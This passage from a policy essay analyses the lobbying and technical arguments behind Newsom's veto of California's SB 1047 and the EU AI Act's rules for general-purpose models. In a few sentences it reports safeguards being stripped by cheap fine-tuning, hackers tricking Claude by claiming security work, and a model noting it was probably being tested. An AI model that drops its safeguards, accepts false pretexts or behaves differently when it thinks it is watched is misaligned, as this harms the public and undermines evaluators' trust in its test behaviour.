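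The letter from the eight House members followed on 15 August. Lofgren signed it, as did Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters and four others. The journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, a critical account, that the letter prominently featured Li's article.

Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill on 16 August. Longterm Wiki reproduces her statement as *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Lofgren's letter and the letter to Newsom. She also referred readers to Li as one of the world's top AI thinkers and linked to the *Fortune* article.

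*Fortune*'s author note described Li as "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'". CalChamber used those words the day after publication, and Pelosi used them nine days later. Both could have copied the note, so the repetition is not evidence of coordination. It does suggest that *Fortune*'s short description was what many readers learned about Li.

Li had founded World Labs, an AI start-up, which neither her article nor the author's note mentioned. Lovely reports that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in the company and that the congressional statements did not mention this either. *Fortune* did mention World Labs on the day of the veto, when Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the company had raised $230 million.

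*Fortune* should have told its readers that Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's leading opponent, had invested in Li's company, World Labs. But the omission does not make Li's argument wrong or show that she wrote on her investor's behalf. World Labs' exposure to the bill was probably small, because a single training run at the $100 million threshold would have used 43% of the money it had raised. Andreessen Horowitz had more to lose, since it had invested in many companies that build on other developers' models.

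The House members do not appear to have got their views from Li. Lofgren's letter to Wiener is dated only one day after Li's article, and its main argument was different. She wrote that the bill lacked a technical foundation because the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". The letter of 15 August made the same point in almost the same words. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reprinted the passage from Lofgren's letter.

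Lofgren and Eshoo set out their sources more fully on 19 August, when they asked the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, not to let the amended bill pass (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They relied on the science committee's Democratic staff, fifteen hearings since 2019 and published research, and pointed to testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist and persistent critic of AI companies. They did not mention Li, but they listed venture capital and industry among the groups their staff constantly talked to.

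So the members, especially Pelosi, seem to have drawn more authority than argument from Li's article. Trade groups then cited the politicians for authority too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna, and the Chamber of Progress coalition pointed to Congress, Pelosi and "national AI leaders". By September, Newsom could have thought that scientists, Democrats and business groups had reached the same conclusion independently, although they had partly been citing one another.

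Outsiders could check at least some of these claims in time, because the bill's text was public and showed whether the shutdown duty covered open-source copies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Li point by point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. Before the Assembly voted, Gandhi wrote to Pelosi and the eight members in *Setting the Record Straight*, asking them to withdraw their opposition if the bill passed. He argued that they had misdescribed both the shutdown duty and the bill's use of federal testing guidance.

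The members wrote on 15 August about a text that the committee was about to change, and Pelosi issued her statement three days before the new text appears in the legislature's record. They had less excuse for opposing the bill after the amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo responded to the changes by praising the new public reporting requirements and supporting the whistleblower protections, but they still thought that the bill had no sound basis in evidence. Lofgren repeated this criticism on 29 September in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

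### The supporters and their interests

The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, is a small non-profit in San Francisco. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has been one of its main funders. In 2023 the center organised a public warning that AI might pose a risk of extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as Roll Call noted. OpenAI opposed the bill a year later.

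The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing for AI systems. Opponents pointed out that the bill's yearly audits could bring it customers. Hendrycks gave up his shares during the campaign. Like Li, he had a stake that readers deserved to know about, but he faced public questions early enough to do something about it.

Eminent scientists also supported the bill, so a legislator who wanted to follow the experts would have found famous ones on both sides. On 7 August, the day after Li's article, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, addressed to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are among the founders of modern AI, Stuart Russell co-wrote the field's standard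 textbook, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor who has long championed open culture. Bengio (2024) made his own case for the bill in *Fortune* on 15 August.

Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August, describing this as a "tough call". His company xAI was training large models, so the bill would have applied to his own business as well as to his rival OpenAI. Fortune (2024) also listed several AI start-ups and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, among the supporters. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign the bill. Some were contradicting their own employers, which suggests that their support was sincere.

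The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote in support of SB 1047, and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a separate letter supporting it. The union was mainly concerned about AI being used to copy performers' voices and likenesses, which the bill did not address. Its leaders may have backed the bill because they distrusted the same companies. The letter's signatories included prominent Democrats, who had some standing with the governor. The signatories told him they hoped he would not act for "a few Silicon Valley giants".

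Anthropic was in neither camp. It asked for the August amendments, obtained many of them and then wrote to Newsom without asking him to sign or veto the bill. Amodei said that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain and still had concerns about some provisions. The amendments reduced Anthropic's own legal exposure. Because of them, Newsom also had a letter from a large developer that considered the bill workable and did not predict that the industry would leave.

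Both sides commissioned polls, and the results depended on how the questions described the bill. CalChamber's pollster told people that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and found 28% in favour and 46% against. YouGov polled voters nationally for Economic Security Project, an ally of one of the bill's sponsors. It told them the bill would require tests for dangers such as biological weapons, and 78% supported it. CalChamber's wording was more misleading, given the bill's $100 million threshold.

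### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out large models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings, and warned that it could give the public a false sense of security. He contrasted it with several "thoughtful proposals" on current harms such as deepfakes (Newsom, 2024). His record lends some support to these stated reasons, since he signed 17 other AI bills that month, and a governor who simply did what the technology industry wanted would probably have signed fewer.

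Newsom's objection to selecting models by size holds up less well, because in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also selects models by training computation, regardless of where people use them. He may have changed his mind, particularly after the expert group he appointed published its report. But SB 53 does not make developers liable for catastrophic harm or require yearly audits, which suggests that in 2024 the burden on developers mattered more to him than the choice of threshold. That burden is still an objection on the merits, though it is also the one companies had lobbied on hardest.

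Senator Scott Wiener complained that he would have welcomed Governor Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. However, Newsom's silence before September is weak evidence of bad faith, because he generally did not comment on pending bills.

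Another explanation is that national Democrats made the veto politically safe. Newsom would have found it awkward to side with Meta and Andreessen Horowitz against his own party's legislators, but much easier once Pelosi and eight House Democrats had asked him to. The timing fits this explanation, and so do some of the arguments. Lofgren had demanded a firmer basis in evidence, and Wiener's reply to the veto suggests that Newsom made a similar complaint. But the members had also argued that the state should defer to Congress, which Newsom did not accept. Wiener was pleased that the governor agreed California had a role to play.

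The members may have had their own motives. Transformer calls Google a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, which must mean its employees and political action committee, because federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates. Pelosi's possible motive concerned her House seat and was unrelated to the industry. Fortune noted in August, citing Politico, that Wiener was interested in the seat and might one day run against her daughter Christine for it. Nobody has shown that the donations or the House seat changed any member's position.

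Newsom's own interests are the hardest explanation for the veto to test. Transformer attributes it to his presidential ambitions and his need for Silicon Valley donors. But a governor with no plans for higher office would also have had reason to be careful, since, as Newsom pointed out, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Such a governor could also have said, as Newsom did at a technology conference in September, that he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness".

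Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, worked hard to defeat the bill. The article gives no spending figures. Companies that lobby in Sacramento report their spending to the state every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but they do not have to divide the total by bill, so even a complete set of these reports would not show the cost of the campaign against SB 1047.

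Newsom himself provided the most suggestive evidence. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* recalls that he told the Los Angeles Times SB 1047 was a rare kind of bill, where the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. If he meant it, private access mattered a great deal, and a firm that had hired one of his friends had more of it than people who wrote an open letter. But he may have been joking, and the bill's supporters had influential friends too. To satisfy Carpenter's third condition, a critic would need to know whom Newsom spoke to in September and what he had intended to do before they called.

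## California's SB 1047: the technical arguments

California's legislators amended SB 1047 at least nine times between March and August 2024, so whether a claim about the bill was true often depends on when it was made. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the versions by date, all public at the time. Several objections that described the February text fairly were wrong about the text Newsom received in September. Other objections were predictions or disagreements of principle that reading the bill could not settle.

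### What changed between February and September

The first draft of Wiener's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, even after other people had modified it. A developer that couldn't exclude this could still train the model, but had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft, follow outside guidance and be able to shut the model down.

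The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the determination and gave all developers of covered models the same duties. It relied mainly on reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model, or other harms of comparable gravity.

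| | Introduced, 7 February | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing |
| Shutdown duty | All copies and derivatives in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Training, and the copies that the developer controls |
| Modified copies | Original developer responsible, however large the modification | Responsibility passes to whoever fine-tunes with 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million |
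| Company's declaration | Safety determination certified under penalty of perjury | Annual statement signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
| Highest civil penalty for a first violation | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of the training computation |

### The shutdown duty and open weights

Li's warning about a mandatory kill switch had a basis in the February text. That draft defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and "all copies and derivative models" on every computer in the possession of "a person", without making clear which person. If the duty covered downloaded copies, which developers cannot recall, a company could not have published the weights of any model that had failed the safety determination.

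By early June the definition exempted copies that people had obtained under a standard licence. CalChamber objected that the exemption was hard to interpret. The objection was fair, because the exemption depended on whether the licensor had granted the licence "on a discretionary basis". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, proposed a simpler rule that excluded derivatives the developer did not control, and told the open-source community that it could "rest easy".

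The staff's reassurance went slightly further than their draft, which still listed "a covered model" without saying that the developer had to control it. Because the draft also classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, the sensible reading excluded downloaded copies, but a cautious lawyer would have wanted the control requirement stated. The final text included it, and on the day of the veto the Los Angeles Times correctly described the duty as covering models that developers "directly control".

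*California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, still misdescribed the bill after the veto. It said developers would have had to install a kill switch, but omitted that this applied only to models they controlled. It also gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "or" $100 million, when the bill required both. The column added that the EU AI Act does not focus on model size, although that Act also has a compute threshold.

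Even without a kill switch, fear of lawsuits might have stopped developers from publishing weights. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, predicted this on *Open Letter*, a petition to Newsom. He pointed out that the open-source community relies on models that large organisations train, and thought the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organisations to share the weights. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, expected the bill to end open development, including of the models that safety researchers use.

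Supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. This was a fair summary of what the bill allowed, though it understated the remaining duties. It could not show how Meta's lawyers would have advised the company, and nobody found out because the bill was vetoed.

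Lofgren also cited a federal report that found too little evidence of extra risk from open models to justify banning them. The bill did not ban them, so the report was relevant only if one already accepted Jain's prediction.

### Responsibility for modified copies

CalChamber wanted "the user who intended to do harm" to be liable instead of the company that had trained the model. Li made much the same complaint. They had read the bill correctly on the main point, because every version required the original developer to consider what modified copies might do.

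The Assembly committee's staff, who favoured the bill, explained the difficulty better than its opponents did. Under their amendments, responsibility passed to another company only if it fine-tuned a model using at least 3×10^25 operations, 30% of the computation threshold for a covered model. The staff compared this requirement with how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, one for every 65 million in the original training.

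Someone could completely change a model's behaviour, and the original developer would still be responsible for it. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across such a range. Their solution was to let the state revise the threshold from 2027, which postponed the problem.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by fine-tuning it on ten examples.

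Supporters answered that the developer is in the best position to prevent a disaster, and that the public is poorly protected if it can hold only criminals responsible. Later amendments also partly addressed the critics' concerns. The final version made a developer liable only for breaking one of the bill's duties, most of which required only reasonable care, so CalChamber's description of liability "automatically defaulting to the developer" was wrong by then. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the civil penalty could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

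The final text may also have contained a drafting mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this category excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1,000, the case that worried both sides. The June version had no cost condition. The drafters probably meant the $10 million condition only for other definitions, and a court might have had to decide how to read the text.

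In August 2025 OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, voluntarily tested modified copies of the larger of its two gpt-oss models before publishing the weights. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3. A developer can therefore test for the modifications it anticipates. Whether it should be liable when it misses one is a value judgement.

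### Training computation as a measure of danger

For each token of training text, each of a model's parameters takes part in about six arithmetic operations: two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Total training computation is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

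6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

which is 36% of the bill's threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, was about this size. With the same 15 trillion tokens, a model would have needed about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26. Anyone who told Newsom that the bill regulated the open models then in use at universities and start-ups had therefore misread it, and could have found out with a calculator.

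The February text also covered any model that performed similarly to one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so a small developer could not be sure from its training compute alone that it was exempt.

The final version's $100 million condition would have raised the compute threshold as computing became cheaper. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. At 50 cents, a developer could use up to 2×10^26 operations before meeting both conditions. The state could revise the compute figure, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from inflation adjustments.

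None of this shows that large models are the dangerous ones. Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, made the fullest case against that assumption in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing, partly because developers find ways to improve a model's performance without training it for longer. Cohere had a commercial interest in the outcome, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

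The Assembly committee's staff accepted much of this argument. They thought that a model trained with a tenth of the threshold's computation might one day be capable of a critical harm, and that models at the threshold might turn out to be harmless. They defended the threshold on the grounds that the state could update it.

Later developments supported Hooker's position more than that of the bill's drafters. Two weeks before the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it computes for longer before replying, but the bill's threshold counted only the computation used in training. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that is about 3.3×10^24 operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which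 was built on V3 and came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

The "similar performance" clause in the February draft might have covered R1. Removing the clause, as legislators did, made the rule more predictable but also made it easier for a capable model to fall outside it. An opponent could reasonably dislike both versions, but could not fairly ask for a clear threshold in one letter and then object in another that the threshold was crude.

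### Whether to regulate uses or models

Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked Newsom to "regulate use cases" so that people would not be afraid to release open models. Travis Porco, who signed the petition without naming an employer, wrote that nobody holds car makers responsible when criminals misuse cars.

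The amendments to SB 1047 did not satisfy critics who objected to regulating developers rather than uses, because the bill still placed its duties on developers in September 2024, as it had in February. However, those duties were limited to extreme harms, so the bill did not cover most uses of AI models.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who often criticise AI companies' claims, had made a more careful version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in who receives the email and why. In their view, efforts to make the model itself safe will often fail, and defences belong elsewhere, such as in email filters.

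This argument is convincing for phishing but weaker for a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, since very few contexts make that harmless and no filter can catch the result later. Porco's analogy is also incomplete, because car makers must meet safety standards before they sell a car, regardless of who drives it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the supporters' case in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that if companies develop dangerous systems first and the state then restricts what people may do with them, nobody can enforce the restrictions on the users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

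One case partly supports each side. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, after telling the model they were doing legitimate security work. Laws against hacking had not deterred them, as Mowshowitz would have predicted. But Anthropic caught them by monitoring their use of the model, which it could not have done if they had been running published weights on their own computers.

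### Whether anyone could test for these dangers

Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too young to support legal duties. She pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not finished its testing procedures and that the industry had no settled guidelines. She wanted rules to deal with demonstrated harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination. Danielle Fong, who runs an energy company, wrote on the petition that nobody can simulate everything a general-purpose model might do.

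The February text was vulnerable to this argument. It required developers to rule out hazardous capabilities in a model that did not exist yet, and to leave a margin for possible later modifications. Legislators later changed the standard to "reasonable assurance", and the June amendments specified that this did not mean certainty. The final standard was reasonable care, which allows that a careful developer may be wrong.

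CalChamber went further, arguing that the bill created a "catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether, because a developer had to test a model to show that it was safe but could not train it until it had done so. That conclusion was false, because the bill had always let a developer skip this safety determination and train the model under a safety protocol. The Assembly committee's staff should have said so, but they agreed that developers were in "an impossible position" and deleted the determination. This also removed an option with lighter duties that CalChamber's members might have wanted to use.

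Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, predicted that under the final standard developers would copy one another to protect themselves in court, and safety practice would stop improving. The bill's text gave this some support, because a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of similar companies. But the comparison could also help a developer whose protocol was better than its rivals', so developers also had an incentive to improve.

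Tests since then have been useful but not conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Under the February wording, Anthropic would have found it hard to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Under the final wording, it could have released the model with suitable safeguards, as it did.

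Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during a test that it was probably being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust. Lofgren was right that the science was immature, but whether the law should have waited also depends on how bad the accidents might be in the meantime, and people weigh that risk differently.

### Prison

The perjury clause that Garry Tan of Y Combinator attacked was in the bill from the start. The February version required a company that made a positive safety determination to certify the basis for it under penalty of perjury. The June amendments applied the same penalty to an annual certificate of compliance and to a second one due within 30 days of a model's release.

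Perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an executive who honestly certified a model that later caused a disaster would not have committed it. Opponents misread the bill when they said that developers might go to prison for failing to foresee misuse, and in September 2024 Brookings counted the claim among several misrepresentations of it. A start-up whose models stayed below the threshold would not have had to certify anything.

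Still, the clause was a reasonable concern. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who had to swear, based on immature tests, that a model met a vague standard would have wanted careful legal advice about the wording. Honest people sometimes refuse to sign things for that reason, and this would have been a better argument than the one Tan made.

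Anyone who repeated the prison claim after the text without the perjury clause appeared on 19 August was wrong. The attorney general could still have brought a civil suit against a company for misleading statements about its safety protocol.

### Which objections Newsom adopted

Governor Newsom (2024) took up the objections to the compute threshold and to regulating models instead of uses in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. DeepSeek's models soon made that warning look more plausible. But if small models are also dangerous, the natural remedy is to cover more models rather than veto the bill.

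He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Whether it did depends partly on how one describes the bill. The developer of a large model used mostly to write recipes would have had to meet the bill's duties, but those duties concerned catastrophic harm and set no standards for recipes.

Newsom sided with neither camp on the science. He wanted rules to follow "empirical evidence and science" and thought the bill lacked an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Yet he also took positions that Lofgren would mostly have rejected: he opposed waiting for a catastrophe, agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, and said California might need to act alone if Congress did not.

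Two of his criticisms overlooked parts of the bill. He wrote that any framework must keep pace with the technology, but didn't mention that the state would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027. He also praised the federal AI Safety Institute for developing evidence-based guidance, which the bill already required developers to consider.

Newsom's veto message does not mention open weights, the shutdown duty, modified copies or perjury, which had dominated the public campaign. The amendments had largely dealt with shutdown and perjury by then, so he had less reason to raise them. His omission of modified copies is harder to explain, since the Assembly's own staff had doubted that a developer could meet the duty covering them. Newsom then chose Li and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, both critics of the bill, and Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court,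 to advise him on what should replace it.

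## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

About nine months before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union agreed on a law that puts binding duties on the developers of large AI models. Opponents of those duties, including the governments of the EU's three largest countries, made many of the arguments that SB 1047's opponents would make a year later. They succeeded in narrowing the duties, and companies later won a long delay for a different part of the law, but the duties on models have applied since August 2025.

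### Parliament's duties and the first objections

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use. It placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and had no separate rules for the general-purpose models that other companies build on. The European Parliament added such rules to its version after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its position, adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, covered every "foundation model", as such models were then called, including open-weight models and those from small developers. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, evaluate their models with the help of independent experts, and register them in an EU database.

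OpenAI was lobbying on the Act by September 2022, when some legislators wanted to class general-purpose systems as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in *Time*, describes a paper that the company sent to EU officials that month. In it, OpenAI said that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Parliament's final position did not class general-purpose systems as high-risk, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported a separate category for foundation models.

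The paper distinguishes between models and their uses, as Andrew Ng later did about SB 1047, and this argument deserved a public answer. But *Time* obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it six days after Parliament's vote, so critics had no chance to reply beforehand.

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Heineken published an open letter against Parliament's text. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed. The signatories warned that developers would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability regardless of how their models were used, and that innovative companies would leave Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert regulator. The best-known figure for the Act's cost, €31 billion over five years, dated from 2021, before the proposal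 contained any duties on foundation models.

### The paper of November 2023

By that autumn, Parliament and the Council, where Spain held the presidency, were negotiating and moving towards a compromise with stricter duties for only the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy had distanced themselves from Spain's approach even before they circulated a joint paper against it on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

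France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period, according to their paper, as quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that developers would have to produce a model card for each foundation model, explaining how it works. Developers who broke the code would face no sanctions at first, according to a Euractiv report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023).

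Briganti (2023) reported in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* that the governments' paper threatened to postpone the whole Act into the new year. The governments objected to placing "un-tested norms" on models like GPT-4. Their objection was reasonable because there was no agreed way to test such a model for dangerous capabilities, and Representative Lofgren later raised much the same objection to SB 1047. But a code of conduct would have had to rely on the same immature tests. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that leaving foundation models out of the Act would be a historic failure.

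### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cédric O

France and Germany each had a young company that they hoped would compete with the American developers. Three former researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind had founded Mistral in Paris that spring. On 6 November, twelve days before the joint paper, Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, announced a funding round of about $500 million backed by Bosch, SAP and other German companies. The heads of both start-ups argued that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying models.

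Cédric O linked Mistral to the French government. He was President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022 and then became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. The French magazine *Capital* reported in December 2023 that he had paid about €176 for shares that were by then worth about €23 million. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, both sat on a committee that advised the government on generative AI.

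In *Trojan Horses* (2024), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, names O as an organiser of the executives' letter and recounts his warning that the Act could "kill" Mistral. It also names as an organiser Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture firm had invested in Mistral. This is campaign research, but the shareholdings are matters of fact, and O and the firm could have corrected any errors.

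O's financial interest was much larger and more direct than any known interest of the American academics who opposed SB 1047, but it doesn't establish that Mistral wrote French policy. Macron had for years wanted French rivals to the American technology companies, and Italy signed the paper even though it had no developer as prominent as Mistral. To meet Carpenter's test for capture, a critic would need evidence of what the French government had planned before Mistral approached it.

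Whether the Act would have destroyed European start-ups depended on the draft. Parliament's version applied to start-ups as much as to Google, so a company of Mistral's size had a reasonable complaint. The compromise, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, threatened start-ups much less. Mistral's only published model in November 2023 had 7 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter for each token, Mistral would have had to train it on about 240 trillion tokens of text to reach the final law's threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta had trained Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of that year, on 2 trillion.

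Negotiators had not settled the threshold in November, so critics could not have made that exact calculation then, but they knew the strict duties were meant for models much larger than Mistral's.

Start-ups that build products on other companies' models had a reason to favour rules for the developers of those models. If a developer has no duty to test and document its model, a small firm that turns the model into a medical product has to do more of that work itself. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, argued in November 2023 that the largest developers should carry their share of the responsibility.

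Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties on models began to apply. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever larger models, but its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg in 2024 that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business. The prediction that the Act would kill Mistral now looks badly exaggerated, although these outcomes don't fully test the warning because nobody could be fined under the model rules until August 2026.

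### What the final text kept

The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | Foundation models, through codes of conduct | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" |
| Main duties | Reduce risks, evaluate with independent experts, register the model | Produce model cards and follow a code | Documentation and a copyright policy for all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for the most powerful |
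| Sanctions | Fines | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |

The Act presumes that a model above its threshold of 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whether or not the developer publishes the weights.

The Act resembles the November paper in some respects. It provides for a code of practice, though as a way to meet legal duties rather than a replacement for them. It also gave developers a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not impose fines, which is close to the three governments' idea of a period without sanctions.

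France, Germany and Italy had the power to demand more. They represent about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the law in the Council. But blocking it would have meant losing the whole Act, including rules on high-risk systems that all three had supported. With elections due in June 2024, Parliament might not have had time to negotiate another.

Parliament could refuse a deal too, and its members had voted for duties on foundation models five months before the paper appeared. Unrelated events at OpenAI then helped Parliament's negotiators. The company's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, and he returned within days. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the episode showed why the public could not rely on voluntary agreements with company leaders.

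The threshold probably made the compromise acceptable to the three governments. It confined the most expensive duties to a handful of models, and no European company was known to have trained one that large. The governments therefore had much less reason to keep fighting on behalf of Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Macron still complained days after the deal that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced. All 27 governments approved the text on 2 February 2024.

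Later that month, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in the company. Some members of Parliament felt misled because they had heard for months that lighter rules would protect an independent European alternative. The partnership weakens the claim that what helped Mistral would necessarily reduce Europe's dependence on American firms, though it does not make Mistral's earlier arguments wrong.

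### Who had access to the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers in a few general sentences, so a great deal depended on the code of practice. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that a company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, but may also comply in another way.

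Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl compared these workshops with the much larger meetings open to civil society, where participants had little time to speak and voted on one another's questions through an online tool.

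Meeting developers separately made sense because they know how their own tests work and may not want to discuss security in front of hundreds of people. But the other participants could not easily answer arguments they had not heard. In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every covered developer had to assess to a list of optional ones. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The change would have pleased developers, but the drafts alone cannot show whether their lobbying caused it.

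OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the final code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Comparing the two public texts shows that Kaplan's second objection, that the code went beyond the Act, was right on one important point. Under the Act, developers can have their own staff test their models, while under the code they are generally expected to use independent outside evaluators for the most powerful ones. Meta could refuse to sign the code, but it still had to comply with the Act, and the Commission had warned that companies that didn't sign might face more requests for information.

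### The call to stop the clock

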